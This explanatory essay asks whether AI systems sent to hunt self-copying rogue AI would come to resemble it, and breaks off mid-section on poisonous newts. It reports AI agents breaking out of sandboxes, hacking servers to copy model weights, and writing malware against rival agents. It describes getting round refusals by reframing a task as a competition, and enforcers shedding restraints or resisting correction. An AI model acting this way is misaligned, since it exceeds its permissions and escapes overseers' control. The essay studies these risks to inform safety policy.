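# Do AI systems that hunt rogue AI come to resemble it?

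## What convergence would mean for an AI enforcer

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users. Safety researchers worry most about rogue AIs that copy themselves, because switching off a single machine no longer stops them. Some have suggested using other AI systems to hunt them. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a proposal for such "hunter/killer" AI in 2025, and Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 467*, suggested that people may need to release their own AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones.

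Suppose a self-copying AI is running on machines whose owners have not noticed it, and a government agency sends a second AI to find and delete the copies. The copies that survive are the ones the second AI could not find. The agency studies these failures, improves the second AI and sends it out again, repeatedly. The second AI may simply become better at detection. It may also become, like its target, a program that breaks into strangers' computers, hides from their administrators, uses their processors and treats damage to a few machines as acceptable.

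An *enforcer* is an AI system deployed to find, contain or remove rogue AI. A *rogue lineage* is a rogue AI together with the copies and altered copies descended from it. An enforcer has to stop the whole lineage, because deleting nine copies out of ten fails if the tenth keeps copying itself. No conflict between enforcers and a rogue lineage has happened yet, so most of the evidence has to come from other hunters, such as predators, self-spreading programs and soldiers.

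### What rogue AI had done by late 2026

By October 2026 AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The best-known case was the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses that case to distinguish four things that people often conflate. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system, and breaking out means leaving the enclosure in which developers run or test an agent. The other two, full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from the inside, were still hypothetical on 9 October, though Sourbut thought they were "perhaps nearby".

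An AI agent can break out of its sandbox, the servers where its commands run, without escaping, because companies keep the model's weights on separate servers. The weights are the very large file of numbers that makes up the model. An agent does not get its weights by reaching the internet from the sandbox, and limits on outgoing bandwidth make so large a file hard to move. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *but have the weights left the server*, applies this to incidents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where agents gained extra privileges and internet access but did not get into other parts of the company.

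The other incidents of the year fit the same pattern. The UK AI Security Institute found agents taking unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity challenge. Scientific American reported that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, graded the 2026 incidents at Level 2 on its loss-of-control scale, citing deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026), a blog post of 30 November, sorts the year's headlines into four categories: an exploited enclosure, a misconfigured test, misplaced trust between programs and a controlled study. None of the four describes a model copying itself out and staying out.

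### Self-copying in experiments

Expectations about whether AI systems could copy themselves have changed quickly. In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) judged it extremely unlikely in the short to medium term because no current model could find and exploit software flaws on the fly. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, which separately tests obtaining resources, extracting the model's weights, installing them on new machines and persisting there. The five models they tested could do many of these parts but posed no credible threat of self-copying.

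In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a web server, extract login credentials and install a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6%, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. The Claude models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. In a further run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

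The targets were easy because each had one planted flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Each also had the expensive graphics processors that a large model needs, and Air and colleagues think finding such machines outside the test is probably the main bottleneck. Security specialists said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract notice.

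Small models on cheap devices would avoid much of this difficulty. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported experiments at Anthropic and concluded that such models might be months away from copying themselves across household electronics, which have no central off switch. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran slowly. On a simulated network of eight devices, a larger open model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight in four out of five trials, while smaller models could do the steps individually but not in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026.

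Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These points are fair, and they mean the result shows only what a model can do when asked, under favourable conditions. The rogue AI that an enforcer would hunt is therefore still a projection, but one that requires much less extrapolation than it did when Rohlf wrote.

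### Whether a rogue lineage would adapt

A lineage evolves only if its copies differ and pass their differences on. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that copies its weight file makes a perfect copy, so it multiplies without evolving. To get variation, Hintze had very small models write out a "genome", a short program that built and trained the next model, so that writing errors acted as mutations. In the simplest version, about 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation broke the program. After Hintze added harmless comments to the code, a misspelt word in a comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's children. Selection did improve such replicators. But selection also tends to lower mutation rates, and a language model, unlike an organism, can lower its own rate to zero. Hintze did not test a more practical method, copying the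 weights and then training the copy a little further.

A copy can inherit notes as well as weights. In the Anthropic experiments, according to Nolan, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The agents in Air and colleagues' runs also improvised, moving the weights by four different methods and configuring each replica differently. A lineage that can leave notes and improvise could adjust to an enforcer even if its weights never changed, and it would adjust faster than Hintze's replicators, which had to train a new model in every generation.

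### Escalation without resemblance

*Convergence* means that the hunter becomes more like the hunted in its methods, permissions or aims. It differs from *escalation*, in which both sides strengthen the traits they fight with, whether or not those traits are the same, so a conflict can escalate for a long time without converging.

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, in *Arms Races between and within Species* (1979), called an arms race symmetric when both sides compete at the same thing and asymmetric when one side attacks and the other defends. Trees that shade one another are in a symmetric race, and each grows taller in response to the others. In an asymmetric race, if prey evolve thicker shells, predators evolve stronger claws. Dawkins and Krebs also proposed the life-dinner principle: the rabbit runs faster than the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox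 only for its dinner. A fox that loses the chase can still breed, so selection acts more strongly on rabbits.

Leigh Van Valen argued in *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973) that a species must keep evolving just to hold its place, because its rivals and enemies evolve too. This is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is.

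The hunt for a rogue lineage begins as an asymmetric race in which one side searches and the other hides, so one would expect escalation without much resemblance. Convergence is most likely in the parts of the race that are symmetric. Both sides need processors to run on, both gain from knowing which machines are open to attack, and the side that reaches a machine first has an advantage in keeping it. The life-dinner principle works against convergence. A rogue copy that loses is gone, while an enforcer that loses can hunt again, so blind selection should shape the enforcer less than its target.

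A test at Anthropic is a small example of a symmetric race between AIs. According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to convert one shared program, each into a different programming language. No agent knew that the others existed. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* adds that within four hours they had written self-replicating malware against their rivals, and that they also disabled user accounts, killed processes and tried to hide malicious code. Incompatible instructions about a shared program were enough to set this off. The three agents were alike from the start and none was hunting, so the test is evidence of escalation but not of convergence.

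### Methods, permissions and aims

Methods converge when the hunter adopts its target's techniques. A *counter-worm* is a self-spreading program written to remove another one. It spreads the way its target does but behaves differently once it arrives. In a *pseudo-operation*, government soldiers pose as insurgents by copying their appearance and habits. The hunter's purpose need not change in either case.

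Permissions converge when the hunter's owners allow it to do what only the target did before, such as entering a machine without its owner's consent or acting before a human has approved. In an AI system, many of the limits on such actions are *guardrails*, meaning trained refusals, filters and permissions. Air and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and the largest Qwen model in 77 of 124 runs against the first target. The Qwen models often gave unauthorised access as the reason. An enforcer ordered to break into infected machines might also refuse, which would give its owners a practical reason to weaken the refusals. This would not be hard, because describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation could get round the Qwen models' refusals, and further training can remove refusals from any model whose weights are public.

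An enforcer's aims converge with its target's when the enforcer begins to pursue similar ends, above all its own survival and growth. This is the most serious kind of convergence and the hardest to detect, because an enforcer that gathers processors for the hunt and one that gathers them for itself behave alike until the hunt ends. After that, an enforcer whose aims have not changed will give back what it took and shut down when its owners order it to.

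### The four traits and the evidence for them

Hunters as different as a computer program and an army can be compared on four traits: speed, stealth, seizure of resources and tolerance of *collateral damage* (harm to people or systems that are not the target). One would expect a self-copying AI to have these traits. The risk report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for instance, lists uncontrolled propagation, excessive use of resources and disruption of other critical services among the dangers of self-replication.

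| Trait | Meaning in a hunter | Evidence for it | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Less time between finding a target and acting | Response times fall, or the owners drop a step of human approval | Faster equipment alone |
| Stealth | Hiding its presence or identity from targets, bystanders or overseers | Disguise, secret entry, missing records | Ordinary secrecy about plans |
| Seizure of resources | Using machines, accounts or property without consent | The owners never agreed, or learned of it afterwards | Resources that the hunter bought or borrowed |
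| Tolerance of collateral damage | Carrying on when harm to bystanders is known or likely | Those in charge saw the harm and kept or loosened the rules | One accident, followed by a correction |

Evidence that an enforcer has converged with the rogue AI it hunts must include an earlier state for comparison and some link between the change and the opponent. If engineers built the enforcer to be stealthy from the first day, its stealth is not convergence, because the enforcer did not change.

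That link will vary with the opponent, most clearly with its speed. The Qwen model that went from Canada to India took about 54 minutes a hop. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. In that time, a single unbranching chain moving at the same pace would pass through more than 250 machines, if it kept finding easy ones. Owners facing an opponent that fast would be under heavy pressure to take humans out of the enforcer's decisions. The replicator that Zhou and Freeman describe would take days to double in number, so a person could still approve many of the enforcer's steps against it.

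Hunters can also win without imitating their targets. The *defender's advantage* is anything the hunter has that its target lacks, such as lawful access, dedicated computing power or public cooperation. An enforcer whose owners can ask a cloud company to shut down a server doesn't need to break into it. Internet-wide worms became rarer in the 2010s, which Rohlf attributes partly to hardened software, quicker patching, better detection and organised efforts to cut worms off, none of which required defenders to behave like a worm. The stronger the defender's advantage, the less an enforcer gains by resembling its target.

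### Three routes to resemblance

An enforcer could change through selection among variants, through deliberate redesign by its owners, or through the influence of the material it handles.

Selection requires several versions of the enforcer that differ, pass on their differences and succeed unequally. The enforcer's owner might run twenty versions, keep the five with the most removals and build the next batch from those. A version that skips the check on who owns a machine would rise in the ranking without anybody intending it. If the score counts removals but not harm, the owner may not notice that the check is being skipped.

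Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that a similar logic governs AI development in general. Companies and armed forces compete, AIs vary, and those that spread will tend to have weak constraints, since an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it. Over many generations, Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be deceptive and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that selection by people with foresight is closer to domestication, in which breeders can choose docility and obedience, and that a ruthless market need not produce ruthless products. They do accept the danger for superintelligent AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. In a hunt, the rogue lineage would be feral and the enforcer domesticated. That is somewhat reassuring, but breeders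 can also select for aggression, as they have with fighting dogs. Convergence is worth taking seriously whichever side is right, because owners can also redesign an enforcer deliberately, without natural selection.

Redesign is also the quickest of the three. When the enforcer loses, its owners work out why and then drop the approval step that took an hour, extend the list of machines it may enter, or retrain it to stop refusing. One decision can alter every copy at once. Unlike drift under selection, redesign usually leaves a record of who ordered the change and why, and the same people can reverse it, though they might not do so once the emergency has passed.

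The remaining way an enforcer could come to resemble its target is through what it reads. To find a rogue lineage, it has to examine code, logs, instructions and the notes that one copy leaves for the next, and a language model can mistake text it reads for an instruction. Rohlf thought the security of AI agents was fairly straightforward in general, but made an exception for prompt injection, the deliberate use of this weakness. The notes in Anthropic's experiment helped later copies install themselves, and an enforcer built on a similar model might pick up the same skills from them, though this is conjecture. Owners could also cause the resemblance themselves. If they train an enforcer on captured records of rogue behaviour so that it can predict the target's next move, it may also learn to behave the same way.

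## The 2025 RAND proposal for hunter/killer AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, considered what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread across the world's computers, or was about to, and threatened an imminent catastrophe. He looked only at measures that would work globally and that the country could take quickly and alone. This excluded cutting the power to a single data centre and deterring or persuading the AI. He studied nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that fight the rogue directly. Vermeer did not recommend any of these options, and told Vox that in discussions of such scenarios "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

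The alternatives to AI tools are drastic, so even a very destructive AI enforcer might seem moderate by comparison. One alternative is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Data center buildings might block much of the pulse, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

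The internet has few central points where it could be shut down. One is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But a rogue AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would also contain the AI but not remove it, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

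Vermeer thought AI tools were more likely to work than the other options, though still highly speculative. In one possible sequence, the tools attack the rogue AI first, an internet shutdown then limits the spread of whatever survives, and the electromagnetic pulse is the last resort. A hunter that travels over the internet would therefore have to be ready early in the crisis, when its owners would have had little time to test it against the real target.

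### Digital vermin

One of the two designs, *digital vermin*, came from Edward Geist, a colleague of Vermeer's at RAND, who imagined digital organisms escaping from simulations into real computers. Vermeer treats the world's computers as an ecosystem that a new species, the rogue AI, is rapidly taking over, and the vermin would be a pest released into it. They would copy themselves onto the machines where the rogue was spreading and tie up the processors with pointless calculations, leaving the rogue little computing power. Vermeer compares them to a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting new processes until a machine has no spare capacity. They would also resemble cryptojacking software, which uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, but they wouldn't mine anything.

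Digital vermin would need to break into new systems, stay there, and modify themselves well enough to settle on unfamiliar machines and compete with the rogue. Ideally they would have a kill switch, so that people could stop them after the crisis. Vermeer thinks the ability to break in is achievable, since a rogue AI that justified such a response would presumably have it already. It is much less certain that vermin could compete. A sufficiently capable rogue might adapt faster and wipe them out, or it might already have closed the weaknesses they would use to get in.

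Vermeer gives two reasons why the kill switch might be optional. Stopping the rogue AI could matter more than recovering afterwards, and the rogue AI might find the switch and use it against the vermin.

The risk that the rogue would use the switch depends on how engineers build the switch. If it responds only to a message signed with a secret key, and the key never leaves a secure building, the rogue cannot operate it just by reading the vermin's code. Self-modification is harder to deal with. A variant whose switch has stopped working spreads as well as the others, and only that variant survives when somebody uses the switch. If the rogue triggered the switch, it would remove the vermin that people could still stop and leave the rest to multiply. People might then win the original conflict but be left with a second self-copying population that they could not turn off.

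### Hunter/killer AI

The other design, *hunter/killer AI*, would spread to the systems the rogue had infected and remove the rogue. It needs the same ability to break in and stay, and it must be able to disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts and has considerable computing resources. It must also remain under human control or be effectively aligned with humans, meaning that it reliably pursues what people want. An earlier self-spreading hunter, the Welchia worm, hunted the Blaster worm in 2003, though Blaster could not change its behaviour in response.

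Removing a rogue AI takes more judgement than starving it, because the hunter has to recognise its target. This could be difficult even on a machine it has fully searched. The Qwen model in Palisade Research's experiments is public, and many companies run such models legitimately, so finding the file on a server would not show that the server was infected. The hunter would have to work out who installed the model and what it was doing, and a mistake would destroy somebody's working system.

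Both designs have some of the four traits from the start, although Vermeer does not list all of them as requirements.

| Trait | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Required, since they must colonise new machines rapidly | Not listed, but it must keep up with an adaptive opponent |
| Stealth | Implied, since they must persist and evade the rogue's countermeasures | Implied by the need to persist on machines that the rogue controls |
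| Seizure of resources | The whole purpose of the design | Needed for entering infected systems, less so for running the AI |
| Tolerance of collateral damage | High, because every host loses processing power and the kill switch is optional | Lower, because only the rogue is a target, though removal could damage the host |

Neither set of requirements includes the consent of the people who own the machines. Traits that a tool has from the start don't count as convergence, but convergence could come later if the tool's owners removed the restraints they had built in. Vermeer's main argument about hunter/killer AI concerns whether the tool's owners could realistically keep those restraints.

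### Control against effectiveness

Vermeer argues that a rogue AI can try any method and change its plans at once because it needs nobody's permission. A hunter without comparable independence has fewer options and may act more slowly, so it may lose. Giving the hunter the same independence would make it more likely to win, but would also weaken its owners' ability to direct or stop it. Vermeer concludes that effectiveness and human control may be mutually exclusive. Using other AI systems as guardrails might not solve the problem, because guardrails strong enough to keep control could leave the hunter unable to compete.

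If this is right, it also undermines the idea of a hunter/killer *tool*. Vermeer defines AI tools as narrow systems whose makers have removed or restricted their agency. A hunter as independent as its prey would not be a tool in this sense, and its owners would be fighting one autonomous AI by releasing another.

Vermeer states the conclusion only as a possibility, and I think that caution is warranted, because restraints differ greatly in what they cost.

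Logging everything the hunter does barely hinders it. Requiring human approval slows it down, which matters mainly against a fast opponent. A rule against entering hospital computers hinders the hunter only when the rogue AI is running on one.

That last drawback would probably grow during a long conflict. Copies of the rogue on machines that were off-limits to the hunter would survive, and an adaptive rogue could learn to move there deliberately. The hunter's owners would then see most of their failures where their own rules applied, and each failure would give them a reason to relax a rule. The hunter would lose its restraints one at a time, starting with those the rogue had exploited most.

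Vermeer requires the hunter to be controlled *or* aligned, so a hunter that truly wanted what people want could be fully independent without being dangerous. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) expected good AIs to fail against out-of-control ones in many scenarios, partly because attack can be easier than defence and partly because people would not trust the good AIs enough. One of the few remedies Byrnes thought might work was a similar kind of AI, one that is friendly but not corrigible, meaning that it does not defer to human correction. Such a hunter would avoid Vermeer's dilemma, but if its makers had misjudged its aims, nobody could correct it.

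### What a data centre can make up for

Vermeer also explains why a restrained hunter might win. The rogue would probably have to gather computing power from many devices and overcome their defences, while the hunter's owners could give it whole data centres. If an AI's capability depends on the computing power available to it, this advantage might outweigh the disadvantage of being kept under control.

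The self-copying experiments at Palisade and Anthropic support this view that a rogue AI would be short of resources. But in setting requirements for the hunter, Vermeer assumes an opponent with access to significant computing resources. The counterargument becomes weaker the more data centres the rogue has entered.

Extra computing power also makes up for some restraints better than others, because it lets the hunter do more things at once but doesn't make a human decide faster. If human approval lengthened each removal from one hour to ten, the owners could still clear as many machines a day by running ten times as many copies of the hunter, provided they had enough people to answer the copies' requests. But a rogue copy that moved every 54 minutes, like the Qwen model in Palisade's test, would have time to move about eleven times before each removal.

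Of the traits a hunter might share with rogue AI, dedicated computing power does most to make seizing resources unnecessary. A hunter that plans in a data centre needs to send only a small program to the infected machine and has no reason to occupy that machine's processors for long. The hunter still has to get into the machine, so the question of the owner's consent remains.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

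AI safety researchers had discussed a more general version of Vermeer's problem for several years. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers competition between humans and unaligned AIs, whose aims differ from what people want. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning money, computing power and other resources that remain useful whatever people later decide to do with them. The name comes from game theory, where some proofs have one player adopt the other's strategy.

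Christiano built on an argument by Jessica Taylor. If an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, the humans' share can be divided among 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each should end up with about as much as the AI, and humans should keep about 99% of the total. The argument fails if the AI has an effective strategy that none of the groups can match. Humans therefore need aligned AI that is *able* to do whatever works for an unaligned one. Christiano later explained that the assumption was meant to be adopted for the sake of argument, which is weaker than claiming that it holds.

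This assumption does not always require convergence, because an analogous strategy need not be identical. If a rogue AI acquires a thousand processors by breaking into them, a government can rent a thousand, with the same effect on the balance of power. An enforcer has to copy its target's methods only where nothing lawful would achieve as much. There may be no lawful substitute for breaking into an infected device whose owner can't be reached, unless its manufacturer can update it remotely.

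Christiano listed several ways the assumption could fail. In one, an unaligned AI could threaten to kill people, and humans might have no equivalent threat to make because the AI is less fragile than they are. Threatening bystanders would be useless to an enforcer, because it would endanger the people the enforcer was supposed to protect and put no pressure on an opponent that did not care about them. An enforcer could still gain from tolerating harm to bystanders, for instance by wiping a machine without first checking what else was running on it. So if an enforcer comes to share a rogue AI's ruthlessness, it is more likely to become careless than to start taking hostages.

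Human error is another vulnerability. Commenting on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes and do worse as a result, especially when unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes. People may also be unable to copy a complex strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano replied that users' wishes could be broad, such as acquiring influence they can use later, so the AI would not need them to work out which resources were worth having. In a hunt, the owners would set the goal and let the enforcer choose the steps. They could then match strategies they did not understand, but they would no longer approve each step, a requirement that Vermeer worried might make them lose the conflict.

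### Fighting AI without a spreading hunter

Some proposals use AI against AI without sending it out to hunt. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) is about autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks for states. Dubber and Lazar expected governments to field such agents before testing them fully, and to lose control of some. An escaped agent could split its model into fragments, store spare fragments in several countries and rebuild itself after losing a few machines. Defenders could not be sure they had eliminated it until they had found every fragment.

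Dubber and Lazar also doubted that the size of AI models would expose such an agent. They cited four breaches, including those at the insurer Anthem and the telecommunications company AT&T, in which hundreds of gigabytes moved without timely detection. An agent could also install its full model only where processors were idle and leave tiny loading programs elsewhere. They conceded that a model scattered across unreliable networks would run more slowly and be harder to hide, but regarded these as engineering problems that a well-resourced state could solve within a few years.

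The 2025 RAND proposal called for research into "counter-AI capabilities". Detection systems would learn the normal behaviour of a power station's network, for example, and flag departures from it. Defenders could feed a rogue agent corrupted data or instructions to make it erratic. They could also build decoy systems, called honeypots, where the agent would install fragments of itself that defenders could then study or dismantle. Telecommunications companies could monitor for unusual copying and might catch it before the agent had spread widely.

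These methods have little in common with the rogue's. A honeypot is a form of deception, so it counts as stealth, but defenders can run one on their own machine, without a break-in and with little risk to bystanders. But most of these methods depend on the agent doing something that defenders can observe. A fragment lying dormant on a neglected server may never touch a honeypot, and a hunter/killer AI is meant to reach such places.

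A government's hunter/killer AI would fit Dubber and Lazar's definition of a military AI cyber agent, so their warnings apply to it as well. They cite hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency, which spread rapidly among criminals and others after a group called the Shadow Brokers published them. They add that somebody could rebuild an AI cyber agent from its model weights alone. A hunter that carried its weights onto machines controlled by a rogue AI could therefore give the rogue AI a copy of them. Keeping the weights in a data centre and sending out only small programs would reduce that risk, which is another reason to prefer a hunter that depends on its owners' computers.

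### What players wanted in RAND's exercises

Officials would decide whether to release a hunter and how far to restrain it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how those officials might think. Starting in spring 2025, the researchers ran a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, with 50 participants in all. The participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played senior national security advisers to the president. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

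In all four runs the players wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues do not mention any proposal for a hunter AI, though some players in every run thought that defence against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI.

Many of the players' other requests relied on the defender's advantage. They wanted companies to help shut down particular systems, backups for essential services, and a private channel to China to coordinate a response. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) also advises developers to prepare fast, flexible ways to contain an AI. But the players thought the US government was poor at shutting systems down. Officials who cannot use their lawful advantages quickly have more reason to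 want a hunter that breaks into systems.

The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was itself disruptive. So the kind of people who would set an enforcer's rules said they would accept collateral damage. This is weak evidence, since nobody in a role-playing exercise has to live with the damage. In two runs, players discussed whether civilians should help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, and could not agree. Some objected that this might wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

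Players suggested working out rules of engagement for such an opponent in advance. For an enforcer, these rules could specify which machines it may enter, what damage it may risk and who may change the limits. Officials could still loosen the rules during a hunt, but they would have to do so openly, and investigators could later compare the enforcer's actions with what its owners had originally allowed.

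## Hunters and hunted in nature

In some contests between predators and prey, or between parasites and hosts, both sides have developed the same abilities, while in others both have changed a great deal without becoming more alike. Whether the two sides become alike depends mostly on what determines who wins an encounter, as a simple model can show.

### A race decided by a difference

Suppose a predator runs at speed x and its prey at speed y, and the predator succeeds with probability

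1 / (1 + exp(−(x − y)))

The predator's chance of success depends only on the difference between its speed and its prey's. At equal speeds it succeeds half the time, and when it is two units slower it succeeds about 12% of the time. If they start at equal speeds and both gain five units, the predator still succeeds half the time, but both have to grow and feed a faster body.

*Approximate Bayesian estimation of coevolutionary arms races* (Nuismer and Week, 2019) combines a formula of this kind with a penalty for traits that differ from the value that would suit each species best if its enemy did not exist. If an animal's trait is d units from that value, its fitness (roughly the number of offspring it leaves) is multiplied by exp(−γd²), where γ sets how steep the penalty is.

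This penalty stops the race. If γ = 0.05 and both sides start at the speed that suits them best, a slightly faster animal at first gains more in the chase than it loses elsewhere, so both sides speed up. Once each side is five units faster, the loss from any further speed matches the gain. The predator still succeeds half the time, but the fitness of both sides has fallen to about 29% of what it was. An animal that slowed down alone would do even worse, because it would lose more chases.

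The model can also include the life-dinner principle of Dawkins and Krebs. Suppose a predator that fails to catch its prey still leaves half as many offspring as one that succeeds, while captured prey leaves none. The race then stops when the prey is only about 2.6 units above its starting speed and the predator about 1.5 above its own. The predator falls behind and catches its prey about a quarter of the time.

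The two traits in the formula need not be the same. Nuismer and Week applied their method to the Japanese camellia and a weevil that bores through the thick wall of its fruit to eat the seeds. The weevil benefits from a longer snout and the plant from a thicker wall. The results supported the idea that each species had driven the other's evolution, though they could not rule out that only one had responded. Both traits can be measured in millimetres, but a long snout does not resemble a thick wall, so an arms race on a common scale makes enemies alike only if both sides are using the same ability.

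### A chase decided by a match

In other contests, having more of a trait does not help. A parasite may instead need a trait that matches its host's. In a simple model, the parasite succeeds with probability exp(−(x − y)²), where x and y are the two trait values. This probability is 100% when the traits match and about 2% when they are two units apart in either direction. If the host's trait shifts by five units and the parasite's follows, the parasite is as successful as before. Neither needs a more extreme trait, and the host's trait can later shift back to where it started.

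*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes two forms of this chase. When a few genes control the match between parasite and host, parasites adapt to the most common type of host, rare types escape and become common, and the parasites then adapt to those. When many genes are involved, the victim can keep evolving new forms and its enemy has to follow. The paper's example of the second form is the crossbill, a bird whose bill has to suit the cones of the local lodgepole pines.

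Much of the work of detecting rogue AI would be a chase of this kind. An enforcer that keeps updating its description of a rogue copy may change as often as its target does, without becoming faster, stealthier or more destructive. The main exception is disguise, where one side has to match the other's appearance. *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model* describes how a harmless butterfly that mimics a poisonous one evolves towards the poisonous one's colours. The poisonous butterfly does better the less the two look alike.

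The way the same two enemies evolve against each other can also change. In laboratory experiments that Brockhurst and colleagues review, a bacterium became more resistant to a virus while the virus became better at infecting it. As resistance became a greater burden on the bacterium, this escalation gave way to a pattern in which different types continually replaced one another. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance is a greater burden, the two never escalated.

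### Cheetahs, lions and their prey

Running is the clearest case of enemies using the same ability. For *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala* (2018), Wilson, Hubel and colleagues put collars with GPS and motion sensors on five cheetahs, seven impala, nine lions and seven zebra in the wild in northern Botswana, and recorded about 222,000 strides. They also took hind-leg muscle samples from 27 animals and measured the power of 174 single fibres. To exclude outliers, they compared the species' movements at the 98th percentile of strides.

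| Predator's lead over its prey | Cheetah over impala | Lion over zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Power of muscle fibres | 19% | 20% |
| Speed | 44% | 31% |
| Acceleration | 50% | 24% |
| Braking | 73% | 70% |
| Turning | 15% | 10% |

The predators' advantage in muscle fibre power was statistically significant for lions and cheetahs combined and for lions over zebra, but not for cheetahs over impala.

Cheetahs and impala outperformed lions and zebra on every measure of movement, so the more athletic hunter has the more athletic prey. But muscle fibre power was about 107 watts per kilogram in cheetahs and 108 in lions, compared with about 88 in both impala and zebra, so a cheetah's fibres are more like a lion's than like those of the impala it chases. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the prey's fibres are less powerful partly because slower fibres use less energy, which helps animals that have to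 travel for food and water. Predators and prey live differently outside the chase, which limits how similar the chase can make them.

The study compared living animals and had no measurements of their ancestors, so it cannot show that any of the four species became faster because of its enemy. An arms race is a reasonable explanation of the pattern, but predators may also choose prey they can catch, which could account for some of it. Lions, for instance, take impala when an opportunity arises but seldom run them down in the open.

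Wilson and colleagues also simulated the last two strides of a hunt. The prey could accelerate in any direction up to its measured limit, and the predator responded one stride later. The researchers defined the chance of capture as the share of the prey's possible positions that the predator could also reach. In this simulation, the prey's best escape was to turn rather than run at full speed. An animal at top speed cannot speed up, so its path is easy to predict. A slower animal can still speed up, and it can turn more tightly, since halving its speed cuts its turning radius to a quarter for the same sideways force. The real prey mostly ran at moderate speeds and seldom braked or accelerated hard. They relied on turning, where their disadvantage was smallest.

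A predator that has to react to unpredictable prey must outperform its prey to catch enough of them. In the simulation, the predator's success fell steeply once its performance dropped below about 80% of the real level. An enforcer that could respond only after a rogue copy had moved would have the same problem, so its owners might want it to be faster than its target.

Hunters can also succeed without winning a race. The simulation gave a single African wild dog an 8.2% chance of catching an impala, but researchers observed a success rate of 15.5%. Wilson and colleagues think that wild dogs rely more on opportunistic captures than on one-on-one chases. According to *Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey*, even cheetahs accelerate hard to close the distance and then slow down to follow the prey's turns.

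### Poisonous newts and resistant snakes

The newts of western North America defend themselves with tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks signals in nerves and muscles. A newt from the most toxic populations can contain 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Some common garter snakes can eat these newts because the poison binds poorly to altered channels in their muscles, but this resistance also makes the snakes slower.

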